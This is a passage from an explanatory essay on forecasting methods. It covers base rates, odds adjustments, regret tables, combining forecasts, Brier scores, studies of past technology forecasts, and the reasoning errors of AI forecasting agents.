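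2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, Popper's name for the search for laws that would let us predict history, has a misguided aim.

McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and controlling population.

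The argument depends on the second step, which Popper supports by saying that if people could know today what they will discover tomorrow, it would not be tomorrow's discovery. The Mises Wire article *Popper and the Course of History* replies that this is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. A professor might similarly tell his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, since nobody can know the answer to a question he doesn't know the answer to. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The reply is logically fair but makes little difference to a forecaster, because the article also calls it a good bet that things nobody knows yet will influence history. *The problem of future knowledge* (Rescher, 2012) likewise concludes that much future knowledge will be inscrutable to people today.

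The argument seems to rule out knowing in advance what people will discover, but not giving probabilities for when something will happen. Suppose mathematicians list 100 open problems and solve 20 of them in ten years. If the remaining 80 are no harder, one would expect about 16 more solutions in the next ten years, and this forecast requires no knowledge of the proofs. The remaining problems probably are harder, so a sensible forecaster would go below 16, though how far below is a judgement. People at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. Forecasters can likewise project solar prices from their past trend without knowing which inventions will lower them.

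Popper himself limited the argument. naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes his statement that it allows predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, and rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. The second step of the argument also concerns rational or scientific prediction. A forecaster who says there is a 30 per cent chance of a cure within twenty years does not claim to have deduced it from a law.

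Malthus could have allowed for farmers learning to grow much more food, even if he didn't know how they would do it. His forecast would then have been a range, with starvation as one possibility. Unknown discoveries are therefore a reason to widen a forecast, and past surprises give some idea of how much.

Popper's argument has more force when the forecast depends on what is discovered. A forecaster in 1850 could have estimated what share of workers would one day have jobs that did not yet exist. But Mokyr and colleagues give cyber security experts as an example of a job that nineteenth-century economists had no way to predict. Any list a forecaster makes of a technology's future effects will have gaps of this kind, so the forecaster has to assign some probability to outcomes that are not on the list.

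### Comparing plans instead of assigning probabilities

Other critics accept that people must prepare for the future but doubt that probabilities help. The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, call the problem radical uncertainty. According to the publisher's summary of their book *Radical Uncertainty*, it arises when people understand the causes of an event too poorly to know its probability, and past data then give no useful guidance. *Radical uncertainty*, a 2020 article from the accountancy body ACCA, quotes them as saying that probability is indispensable for some problems, but that most decisions in business, finance and politics are too complex and too vaguely defined for it.

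The economist Milton Friedman took the opposite view. In an earlier column, *Radical uncertainty*, Kay quotes him as writing in 1976 that the distinction between risks with knowable probabilities and uncertainties without them was not valid. One can reject Friedman's position and still think that Kay and King give up on numbers too soon.

Kay and King use the example of the COVID-19 pandemic. They say that people knew pandemics were likely, but not enough to give a probability that a virus would emerge from Wuhan in December 2019. They are right about the city and the month, but a health ministry deciding how many masks to store didn't need to know those. It needed the chance of a pandemic in the next ten years or so. There were four influenza pandemics between 1900 and 2019, or about one every thirty years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is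 about 28 per cent. This estimate is rough and doesn't cover how severe the pandemic would be, but a ministry could plan with it.

UnHerd's *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020) objects that the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters do assign probabilities to political and medical events, check their calibration, and systematically outperform intelligence analysts. UnHerd reports that Kay and King dismiss this record because it covers only well-defined questions. They have a point. Although forecasters can often turn a vague question into a precise one, the decision may depend on a different question.

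Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed an alternative called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works or how likely its possible futures are. Analysts start with several plans rather than a prediction, and use a computer to test each plan in many possible futures. They look for the conditions in which a plan fails and revise it, aiming for one that does tolerably well in most futures.

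One common measure is regret, the difference between what a plan costs in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have cost. Suppose a delivery company has to build a depot and doesn't know how quickly electric vans will replace diesel ones. The table gives invented costs in millions, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Electric vans take over quickly | They take over slowly | They never take over |
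|---|---|---|---|
| Large charging depot | 10 (0) | 15 (3) | 20 (12) |
| Small depot with room to expand | 16 (6) | 12 (0) | 14 (6) |
| Diesel depot | 24 (14) | 16 (4) | 8 (0) |

The largest possible regret is 12 with the large depot, 6 with the small one and 14 with the diesel one. A company that wants to avoid a serious mistake would choose the small depot, and it can decide this without assigning any probabilities.

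But this result depends on which futures the company includes. If it leaves out the one in which electric vans never take over, the largest regret becomes 3 for the large depot and 6 for the small one, so the large depot becomes the better choice. The company could justify that omission only by saying that this future is too unlikely to worry about, which is presumably why it left out a future in which cities ban all delivery vans. In a criticism of Popper, the philosopher Wesley Salmon argued more generally that when people have to act, the best choice depends on predicting what will happen.

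The objection still holds in part, because a decision may not require a precise probability. If there is a one in three chance that electric vans take over slowly, the small depot has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of a quick takeover is between 19 and 42 per cent. Managers who put that chance at 25 and 40 per cent can build the small depot without settling their disagreement. Unlike a single forecast, the table also shows when their disagreement would change the decision.

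Comparing plans is most useful when people cannot agree on probabilities and can choose a plan that is easy to change later. It is less useful to someone who has to commit to one large investment, or to someone who publishes a forecast for readers with many different plans. Both need to know how likely a quick takeover is.

### When people say "this time is different"

Anyone can dismiss an inconvenient historical record by saying that the process that produced it may have changed. People have been saying for more than two centuries that new machines would leave workers without jobs, and Mokyr and colleagues conclude that these predictions of widespread unemployment were "by and large, wrong".

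In 1772 Thomas Mortimer wished never to see machines such as saw mills, which he thought would take useful work from thousands of people. The economist David Ricardo had believed machinery benefited everyone, but by 1821 he had decided it was often very harmful to workers. In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later ran the American government's labour statistics, expected machines to keep displacing workers faster than new jobs could absorb them. In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin cited with approval a union leader's prediction that as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour force would be needed within thirty years to produce all the goods people wanted. The thirty years ended in 2025, when far more than 2 per cent of the world's workers were still farming and making things.

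Mokyr and colleagues explain why the earlier fears did not come true. The machines of the early nineteenth century could do only a limited number of the tasks people did. They also created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new products led to new industries, which economists at the time almost entirely failed to foresee.

This record is a good reason to doubt the next such prediction, but it contains fewer separate cases than two centuries of alarm might suggest. The alarms have often come when the economy was doing badly, as in the 1930s and the 1970s, so some were probably responses to recessions more than to machines. Suppose a forecaster counts five waves of mechanisation, none of which caused lasting mass unemployment. By the formula used for the cooking robot, the chance that the sixth will is one in seven, or about 14 per cent. That is low, but high enough that most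 people would take precautions against a disaster.

The record is much less reassuring about workers' incomes. Factories destroyed the livelihoods of handloom weavers and frame knitters fairly quickly after 1815. Mokyr and colleagues cite an estimate that British wages rose by less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, and by many estimates pay took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity. Someone who forecast in 1815 that many weavers would never recover their incomes would have been right, even though machines did not permanently reduce the number of jobs.

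A claim that things have changed deserves more attention if it rests on a difference that people could not have pointed to in the earlier cases. Mokyr and colleagues point out that the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not reason, read or make quick decisions. If artificial intelligence and robotics continue on their present course, future machines will do these things in at least some settings. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* puts more weight on this difference, arguing that machines are now substituting for human brains for the first time. Ricardo could not have said that about the machines of 1821. The difference weakens the comparison with earlier waves but doesn't show that the outcome will differ, since new products may again create work that nobody has thought of.

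Mokyr and colleagues find it "frighteningly plausible" that large parts of the labour market will be disrupted this time, but consider the more extreme fears, such as permanent mass unemployment, "highly unlikely". This is partly because they expect that most people will still be relatively good at some tasks. They do not give a probability, so a reader cannot tell whether "highly unlikely" means 1 per cent or 15 per cent.

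## Turning the historical evidence into a stated guess

A forecaster who has studied the past cases and noted what they leave open still has to choose a number. Part of it comes from the record and part from judgement, and other people can question the judgement more easily if the forecaster keeps the two apart. One way to do this has six steps:

1. Word the question so that anyone can settle it later.
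2. Write down the base rate, or several if more than one reference class is reasonable.
3. List how the target differs from the past cases, and which way each difference pushes.
4. Adjust the base rate for those differences.
5. Collect guesses from people who have worked separately, and combine them.
6. State a probability or range, with the reasons and what would change it.

### Wording the question

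"Will cooking robots catch on?" is too vague to settle. "Will at least half of the country's households own a cooking robot 25 years after the first one goes on sale?" is more precise, but the forecaster still has to name the survey they will use to answer it and say whether a rented robot counts as owned.

Small details in the rules for settling a question can change what has to be forecast. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. The agents could search a frozen copy of the web with nothing published after the forecast date. FutureSearch, the company behind the study, reports that each question's rules typically run to several hundred words. One question asked whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October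 and 31 December. They had begun a two-week strike on 13 October, and one agent first concluded that the answer was already yes. It then noticed that strikes begun before the 15th did not count, so the question was whether a second strike would follow.

### Adjusting in odds

Based on the class of expensive household devices, the cooking robot has an 18 per cent chance of reaching half of households, rounded here to 20 per cent. Unlike most devices in that class, the robot takes over a daily chore. To quantify this difference, the forecaster estimates how much more common the feature is among devices that succeed than among those that fail.

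Suppose successful devices are three times as likely as failed ones to take over a chore. Out of 100 expensive devices, 20 succeed and 80 fail. If 60 per cent of the successes take over a chore and 20 per cent of the failures do, there are 12 chore-saving successes and 16 chore-saving failures. The robot's chance of success is then 12 out of 28, or about 43 per cent.

Only the ratio of 60 to 20 affects the result, so the forecaster can skip the counting and work in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

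odds = p/(1 − p)

new odds = old odds × multiplier

A 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by three gives 0.75, and 0.75/1.75 is 43 per cent again.

| Base rate (%) | Multiplier of 1.5 | Multiplier of 3 | Multiplier of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 25 | 40 |
| 20 | 27 | 43 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 | 67 | 80 |

Multiplying the probability itself by three is a mistake. It would turn 20 per cent into 60, and 40 per cent into an impossible 120.

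The base rate comes from the historical record, but the multiplier is the forecaster's judgement. In the invented record of nine expensive devices, the only success saved a chore, and so did one of the eight failures, which gives a multiplier of eight. That ratio is unreliable because it rests on one success. The forecaster therefore has to reason about how much people will pay to avoid cooking. Colleagues who choose multipliers of 1.5 and 6 will forecast 27 and 60 per cent. If they write their multipliers down, they can at least see that they disagree about the buyers rather than the record.

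Each piece of evidence should count only once. A second, independent fact that also deserves a multiplier of three would raise the chance from 43 to 69 per cent. But if a newspaper reports strong advance orders and a bank then recommends the maker's shares because of that report, the recommendation is not new evidence. Similarly, a forecaster who starts from the record of chore-saving machines can't raise the robot's chance because it saves a chore, since every machine in that class does.

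That person starts from 57 per cent and adjusts downwards for the price. Both routes use the same two facts about the robot, so they should give the same probability. The second route gives 43 per cent only if a high price is about 1.8 times as common among failures as among successes. If the forecaster believes it is four times as common, this route gives 25 per cent, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. A forecaster who can't tell which should report the range from 25 to 43 per cent.

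### Whether people can learn this

The best evidence that forecasters can learn such methods comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in four of its tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a course of less than an hour or to no training. Each year the volunteers could answer 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The course covered base rates, averaging, common biases and how far to revise a forecast given the strength of new evidence. Later versions added advice on political leaders and institutions.

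The volunteers who took this course had lower average errors than the untrained ones in each of the four years, by 10, 12, 6 and 7 per cent. On a yes-or-no question, the first year's gain is about the same as always putting 56 per cent on the right answer instead of 54. This improvement is small, but good for an hour of training. Chang and colleagues left out anyone who forecast on 30 questions or fewer, so they did not compare everyone they had assigned, and differences between the groups in who dropped out could have affected the result.

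In the first year, another group learned to challenge assumptions, look for causes and imagine the best and worst cases. Its errors were 11 per cent lower than the untrained group's, so it did as well as the group that had studied base rates. Perhaps any course that makes people think through a question methodically would help.

One result does favour reference classes (the course called them comparison classes). In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the course's ten principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes had the lowest average error, and this was the only principle with a statistically significant link to better accuracy. But the forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and skilled people may simply think of them more often. These links can be misleading: post-mortems had the worst average error, probably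 because people write them after a bad forecast. Chang and colleagues caution against concluding that the other principles played no role.

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on technology forecasts that take decades to settle, and nobody could finish one soon.

### Combining guesses

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 30 and 60 per cent, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.16, which average 0.325. The average of their forecasts, 45 per cent, has a squared error of about 0.303. The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors, and the difference grows as the forecasters disagree more. It can be larger than the best forecaster's error, as it is here, but people seldom know in advance who the best forecaster will be.

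The average of several forecasters' predictions is sometimes more accurate than those of the best individual forecaster. When Liptay and colleagues averaged the forecasts of four AI agents, the mean squared error was 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the most accurate agent. FutureSearch says the simplest part of its best system is running the same agent more than once and averaging the results. Chang and colleagues cite research in which asking people the same question twice pushed them to check their first answer.

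A well-organised group can fairly easily beat a simple average of everyone's forecasts. The Good Judgment Project did so, according to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) in *Forecasting tournaments*, by training people, putting them in teams, grouping the best together and tuning the rule that combined their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives a rough scale on which the average person scores 0, a crowd 25, professional forecasters 35 and the best team 40 to 50. Some of these figures are admittedly guesses, but their order matches the Good Judgment Project's experience.

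A simple average can also waste information. Suppose three forecasters all start from 20 per cent, and each knows a different fact that should triple the odds. Each says 43 per cent, and so does their average. Someone who knew all three facts would multiply the odds by 27 and say 87 per cent. If all three forecasters know the same fact, 43 per cent is correct. Nobody can tell from the guesses alone whether the forecasters know the same fact or different ones, so they should write down their guesses separately, then exchange reasons and revise.

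### Stating the guess

A finished forecast for the cooking robot might read: "We put the chance that it reaches half of homes at about 40 per cent, though reasonable people could say anything from 25 to 60. Roughly a fifth of expensive household devices have reached half of homes, and we think saving a chore triples the odds. We would drop to about 20 per cent if fewer than one home in fifty had a robot five years after launch. We think a start that slow is three times as likely if the robot is going to fail than if it is going to succeed."

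When forecasters state how a particular piece of news would change their guess, they give critics something specific to attack. They also commit themselves before they have a reason to explain the news away. If they are forecasting a quantity, such as the share of homes with a robot in 2050, they should give a range and the probability that it will contain the answer.

Imagining that the forecast has failed, and asking what the most likely reason is, may help a forecaster decide what would change it. Liptay and colleagues compared the written reasoning of FutureSearch's best system with that of three ordinary agents. This kind of check was among the three most prominent considerations in 38 per cent of the best system's explanations and in 4 to 10 per cent of the others'. But the designers had given the best system a set structure for its explanations, so the difference may come partly from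 the format. The evidence for revising forecasts is somewhat stronger. In all four of Chang and colleagues' tournaments, people who updated their forecasts more often on each question were more accurate, even after allowing for training and cognitive ability.

### Adjusting too little

A forecaster can start from a sound base rate but keep using it after the process that produced it has stopped. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* gives several examples from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's large language model (LLM). In one, the European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. The agent put the chance of another amendment between 15 October and 31 December at 95 per cent, and gave the same figure when FutureSearch ran it again.

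The next amendment came in March 2026. The September package had been a comprehensive overhaul ahead of a deadline in mid-October, so the reason for the frequent amendments had gone. The agent had found this information but concluded that a long pause would contradict "established patterns". Suppose it had instead put a 70 per cent chance on the process having ended, and a 15 per cent chance on an amendment in that case. Its forecast would have been

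0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 15% = 39%

Another question was whether New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw at least 1.3 million ballots. No mayoral election had done so since 2001, and the agent gave it a 25 per cent chance. FutureSearch put turnout at 2.2 million. The earlier races had been uncompetitive. The primary's rules had excluded about 1.4 million voters, and an independent candidate was trying to win them over. Turnout in the 2025 primary had already matched that of recent general elections.

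FutureSearch chose these cases from the agent's failures after learning the outcomes. It also sells access to its own forecasting system, which it ranks first on its latest benchmark. A forecast of 25 per cent isn't a mistake merely because the event happened, since one in four events given that forecast should happen.

A better check comes from the paper by Liptay and colleagues, in which human experts reviewed the 130 questions on which the Opus agent had done worst, either overall or compared with FutureSearch's better system. The experts found serious reasoning errors in 24. One type of error was sticking to a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it, but Liptay and colleagues don't say how many of the 24 involved it. FutureSearch has the impression that agents make this error more often than the opposite one. To test that, someone would have to review the successes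 as well.

The paper's case from Brazil is more persuasive than the sanctions or turnout examples, because a system that did not know the outcome made a better forecast. In 2025, Brazil's Congress had repeatedly scheduled a bill on recycling and reuse without voting on it. The Opus agent gave the bill a 30 per cent chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year, while the better system gave it 70 per cent because Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit. The house passed it 12 days before the summit opened. None of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit or the climate. On a second run the agent found the summit, but its forecast was still only 35 per cent.

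Going from 30 to 70 per cent means multiplying the odds by 5.4. That is a lot to attribute to one summit, and a single success doesn't show that 70 was the right figure. Still, it seems clear that the agent should have looked for a reason Congress might act now.

### Adjusting too much

People who forecast their own projects usually make the opposite mistake. Kahneman's textbook team and the students with the computer assignment both knew a lot about their own plans, and that knowledge made them too optimistic. Odds help explain why such details deserve little weight. A feature can multiply the odds of success by at most one divided by the share of failures that also had it. If 80 per cent of late projects had a detailed plan, having one multiplies the odds of finishing on time by at most 1.25, which would raise a 20 per cent chance to about 24 per cent.

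Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed Kahneman and Tversky's proposal into reference class forecasting, a procedure for planners. The planner collects finished projects of the same kind, calculates the percentage by which each exceeded its budget, and raises the new project's budget by a percentage that would have covered the overruns on a chosen share of them. Suppose half of finished tram lines exceeded their budgets by 30 per cent or less, and 80 per cent by 60 per cent or less. If engineers estimate that a new line will cost £200 million, the planner would budget £260 million for an even chance of staying within it and £320 million for an 80 per cent chance.

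The routine leaves little room to argue that the new line is special, which is a useful check when the forecaster wants the project approved. The title of Flyvbjerg's 2008 paper on the method includes "strategic misrepresentation" alongside optimism, and a planner who understates costs on purpose can always find reasons why this project is different. Chang and colleagues cite that paper, among others, to support the claim that teaching people reference class forecasting works better than merely warning them about neglected base rates. It is harder to establish whether the method improves actual budgets. Builders may spend a larger budget because they have it, so fewer overruns would not prove that the forecasts had improved.

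The choice of reference class still matters, but a forecaster with enough data can test it. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) used records of 21,808 American firms. It grouped each firm with others that resembled it on one measure, then checked whether the firm's later sales growth matched what the group implied. Past operating margins, the share of sales left as profit after running costs, worked particularly well as the measure. But only 48 per cent of firms remained in the data after ten years. If 40 per cent of those remaining had doubled their sales, they would make up 19 per cent of the firms at the start.

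Intelligence analysts have made some of the largest adjustments on record. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies stated with high confidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Chang and colleagues calculate that 13 per cent of all countries, and 17 per cent of those in the Middle East, had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons at the time. Going from 17 to 90 per cent requires multiplying the odds by 45, and going from 13 per cent requires multiplying them by about 58. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so a large multiplier was reasonable, but one of 45 needed very strong evidence. Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered a base rate, and a commission later determined that Iraq had no such weapons.

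No single rule can keep a forecaster from adjusting the base rate either too much or too little. Staying close to the base rate makes sense when there are many finished cases and the forecaster wants a particular answer. A large adjustment is easier to defend when the forecaster can name what produced the old pattern and show that it has stopped.

### Multiplying a chain of steps

If a target has no close precedent, a forecaster can break it into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply the results. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this with ten steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened. They defined transformative AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The contest's judges put the chance of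 this by 2043 at between 10 and 45 per cent.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance given earlier steps (%) | Running product (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60 | 60 |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40 | 24 |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16 | 3.8 |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60 | 2.3 |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46 | 1.1 |
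| Regulation does not derail progress | 70 | 0.7 |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90 | 0.7 |
| War does not derail progress | 70 | 0.5 |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90 | 0.4 |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95 | 0.4 |

Only some of these figures are based on much historical evidence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a depression happens once every 200 years, which gives about a 10 per cent chance of one in twenty years, and that a depression would have an even chance of delaying AGI beyond 2043. For the algorithms, they wrote that it was "hard to say".

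They also acknowledged that a framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Small changes compound across so many steps. Doubling the odds at every step would have raised the answer from 0.4 per cent to 3.3 per cent, and tripling them would have raised it to 8 per cent.

The steps may also share causes. Suppose each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance if AI turns out to be easy and a 30 per cent chance if it turns out to be hard, and both are equally likely. Each step then has a 60 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 0.6 per cent. But the chance that all ten happen is 17 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which AI is easy. If the earlier steps have all happened, the second step has a 75 per cent chance, the third 84, and the later ones close to 90. Few people raise their estimates that much as they work down a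 list, because they have to imagine having already been wrong about how hard the problem is.

A critic on the EA Forum page for *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* objected instead that the case was "unnecessarily conjunctive", because success in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the need for cheap chips. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average. All five are above average one time in 32, while the sum is above average half the time. The critic later conceded that the paper allowed for algorithms much more efficient than the brain, but only within the step on running costs.

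Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. Without that assumption, they would have put the probability of the growth in chip production far below 46 per cent. They had also lowered their estimates for some later steps because they expected AGI to increase the risk of war and heavy regulation. Both sides accepted multiplying conditional probabilities but disagreed about whether the estimates had been adjusted enough for the earlier steps. The critic doubted that the method would have worked on historical examples, but did not try it on any.

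Kahneman and Tversky used the same arithmetic to explain why planners are too optimistic. It suits a project that has one route to completion and many separate ways to fail, but it suits an invention less well because people can try several routes and switch when one is blocked.

All ten steps run to 2043, so none can have a final score yet, but there is already some evidence on running costs. The Opus agent in Liptay and colleagues' test cost 55 cents per question and typically ran for five or six minutes, or about $6 an hour. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI forecasters have come close to the accuracy of top humans. Forecasting is one kind of skilled desk work, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said that cheap but uneven AI would not count. Even so, this evidence suggests that some expert work needs far less computing power than their estimate for the human brain implied.

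If that justifies tripling the odds of the step on running costs, its probability rises from 16 to 36 per cent, and the final answer rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. Even if that step were certain, the final answer would be only 2.5 per cent with the other nine estimates unchanged. But those estimates should probably change too, because whatever made AI cheaper than expected may also make several of the other steps more likely.

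## Scoring guesses and the record of past technology forecasts

FutureSearch's agent gave a 95 per cent chance that the European Union would amend its Iran sanctions by the end of 2025, and the EU did not. Someone who had said 70 per cent would also have been wrong, but less badly. People need a rule for scoring forecasts to compare the two and to learn over time whose judgement to trust.

### The Brier score

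For an event that either happens or doesn't, the usual rule is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability (%) | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 95 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |

A failed 95 per cent forecast scores 0.90, which is nearly twice as bad as the 0.49 for a failed 70 per cent forecast. Someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If she says 95 per cent to sound confident, her expected score worsens to 0.27. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this one proper because forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

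### Good guesses and lucky ones

Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70 per cent of the time. A careful forecaster gives each event a 70 per cent chance, and a reckless one gives it 95 per cent. On a single event, the reckless forecaster has a 70 per cent chance of getting the better score. Over ten independent events that chance falls to about 15 per cent, and over fifty to about 2 per cent. One success is therefore poor evidence of good judgement, and someone who forecasts a single technology 25 years ahead may never see enough outcomes to show whether their judgement is good.

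Forecasters can start scoring their guesses sooner by adding short-term forecasts to a long-term one. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) suggests that anyone who forecasts a capability for 2040 should also name signs to look for in 2028, 2032 and 2036. However, skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to the long-term one.

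Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of 20 independent events a 90 per cent chance will see 16 or fewer happen about 13 per cent of the time, so a result of 16 is only weak evidence of overconfidence. If 160 out of 200 such events happen, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of someone who says "50 per cent" before every toss of a fair coin. Of the 100 invented household devices in the previous section, 20 succeeded. A forecaster who gives every device a 20 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. Another gives 43 per cent to the 28 devices that save a chore, of which 12 succeeded, and 11 per cent to the other 72, of which 8 did. She is just as well calibrated but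 scores better, at 0.14, because she can partly tell the successes from the failures.

Scores are comparable only when the questions are equally hard. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports scores from the October 2025 leaderboard of the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys and tests forecasters. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.081, and the language model GPT-4.5 had 0.101. Someone who always put 72 per cent on the right answer would score about the same as the superforecasters, and 68 per cent would match GPT-4.5. These scores should not be compared with the 0.125 that Liptay and colleagues' averaged agents scored, because those agents answered different questions.

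### Forecasts that nobody can score

In 1964, somebody forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Muehlhauser, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, cites this as too vague to judge, because the forecaster didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Another forecast from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet made that true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

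A number makes a forecast easier to check, but people still have to agree on how close is close enough. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. That is an error of 4 per cent in the population but about 12 per cent in its growth since 1975. Sometimes the data needed to check a forecast don't exist. Another 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, and the researchers who checked it found figures for other years but not for 2000.

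Most long-range forecasters also leave out how confident they are, or use words like "likely" instead of giving a probability. This makes their record hard to judge. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each one a 50 per cent chance, but a bad one if they gave each 90 per cent.

### Three studies of past forecasts

Researchers have tried to measure how past technology forecasts turned out. The best-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn, co-founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" through "Okay" and "Not Yet" to "Oops" and "What?". Albright counted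 a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

About 45 of the 100 forecasts were judged correct. The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to computing and communication equipment already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. The 80 per cent figure probably covers few forecasts, since the list was divided among nine fields.

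Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations on their main list to arrive. He bases this partly on a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one imply a chance of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the first hundred were more likely still. A person who gave each of the hundred a 90 per cent chance would have a Brier score of 0.45, and one who gave each a 65 per cent chance would have scored 0.29. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 per cent every time. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict the future, so they might have objected to being scored.

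The Tauri Group, a consultancy, began a much larger collection of forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Its analysts first verified 310 forecasts. In an extension completed in 2012, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Members of the team analysed the forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). They compared nine attributes, including the field, the type of publication and the maturity of the technology. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy.

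Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, that means between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. The longer-range forecasts did worse even though the rule gives them a wider margin, which is six years either way for a forecast twenty years ahead and about seven months for one two years ahead.

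Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a far more favorable result. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored how far each statement had come true from 0 to 1, with four to ten judges per statement. A technology counted as available if, by 2020, anyone in the world had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use.

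The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about information technologies, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, written for a general audience, Kott (2019) said long-term predictions of military technology are correct about 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

### Why the figures disagree

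| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45 |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon on either side | 38–39 |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more ahead | The same | 14 |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military statements, 20–30 years ahead | Average degree of truth | 76 |

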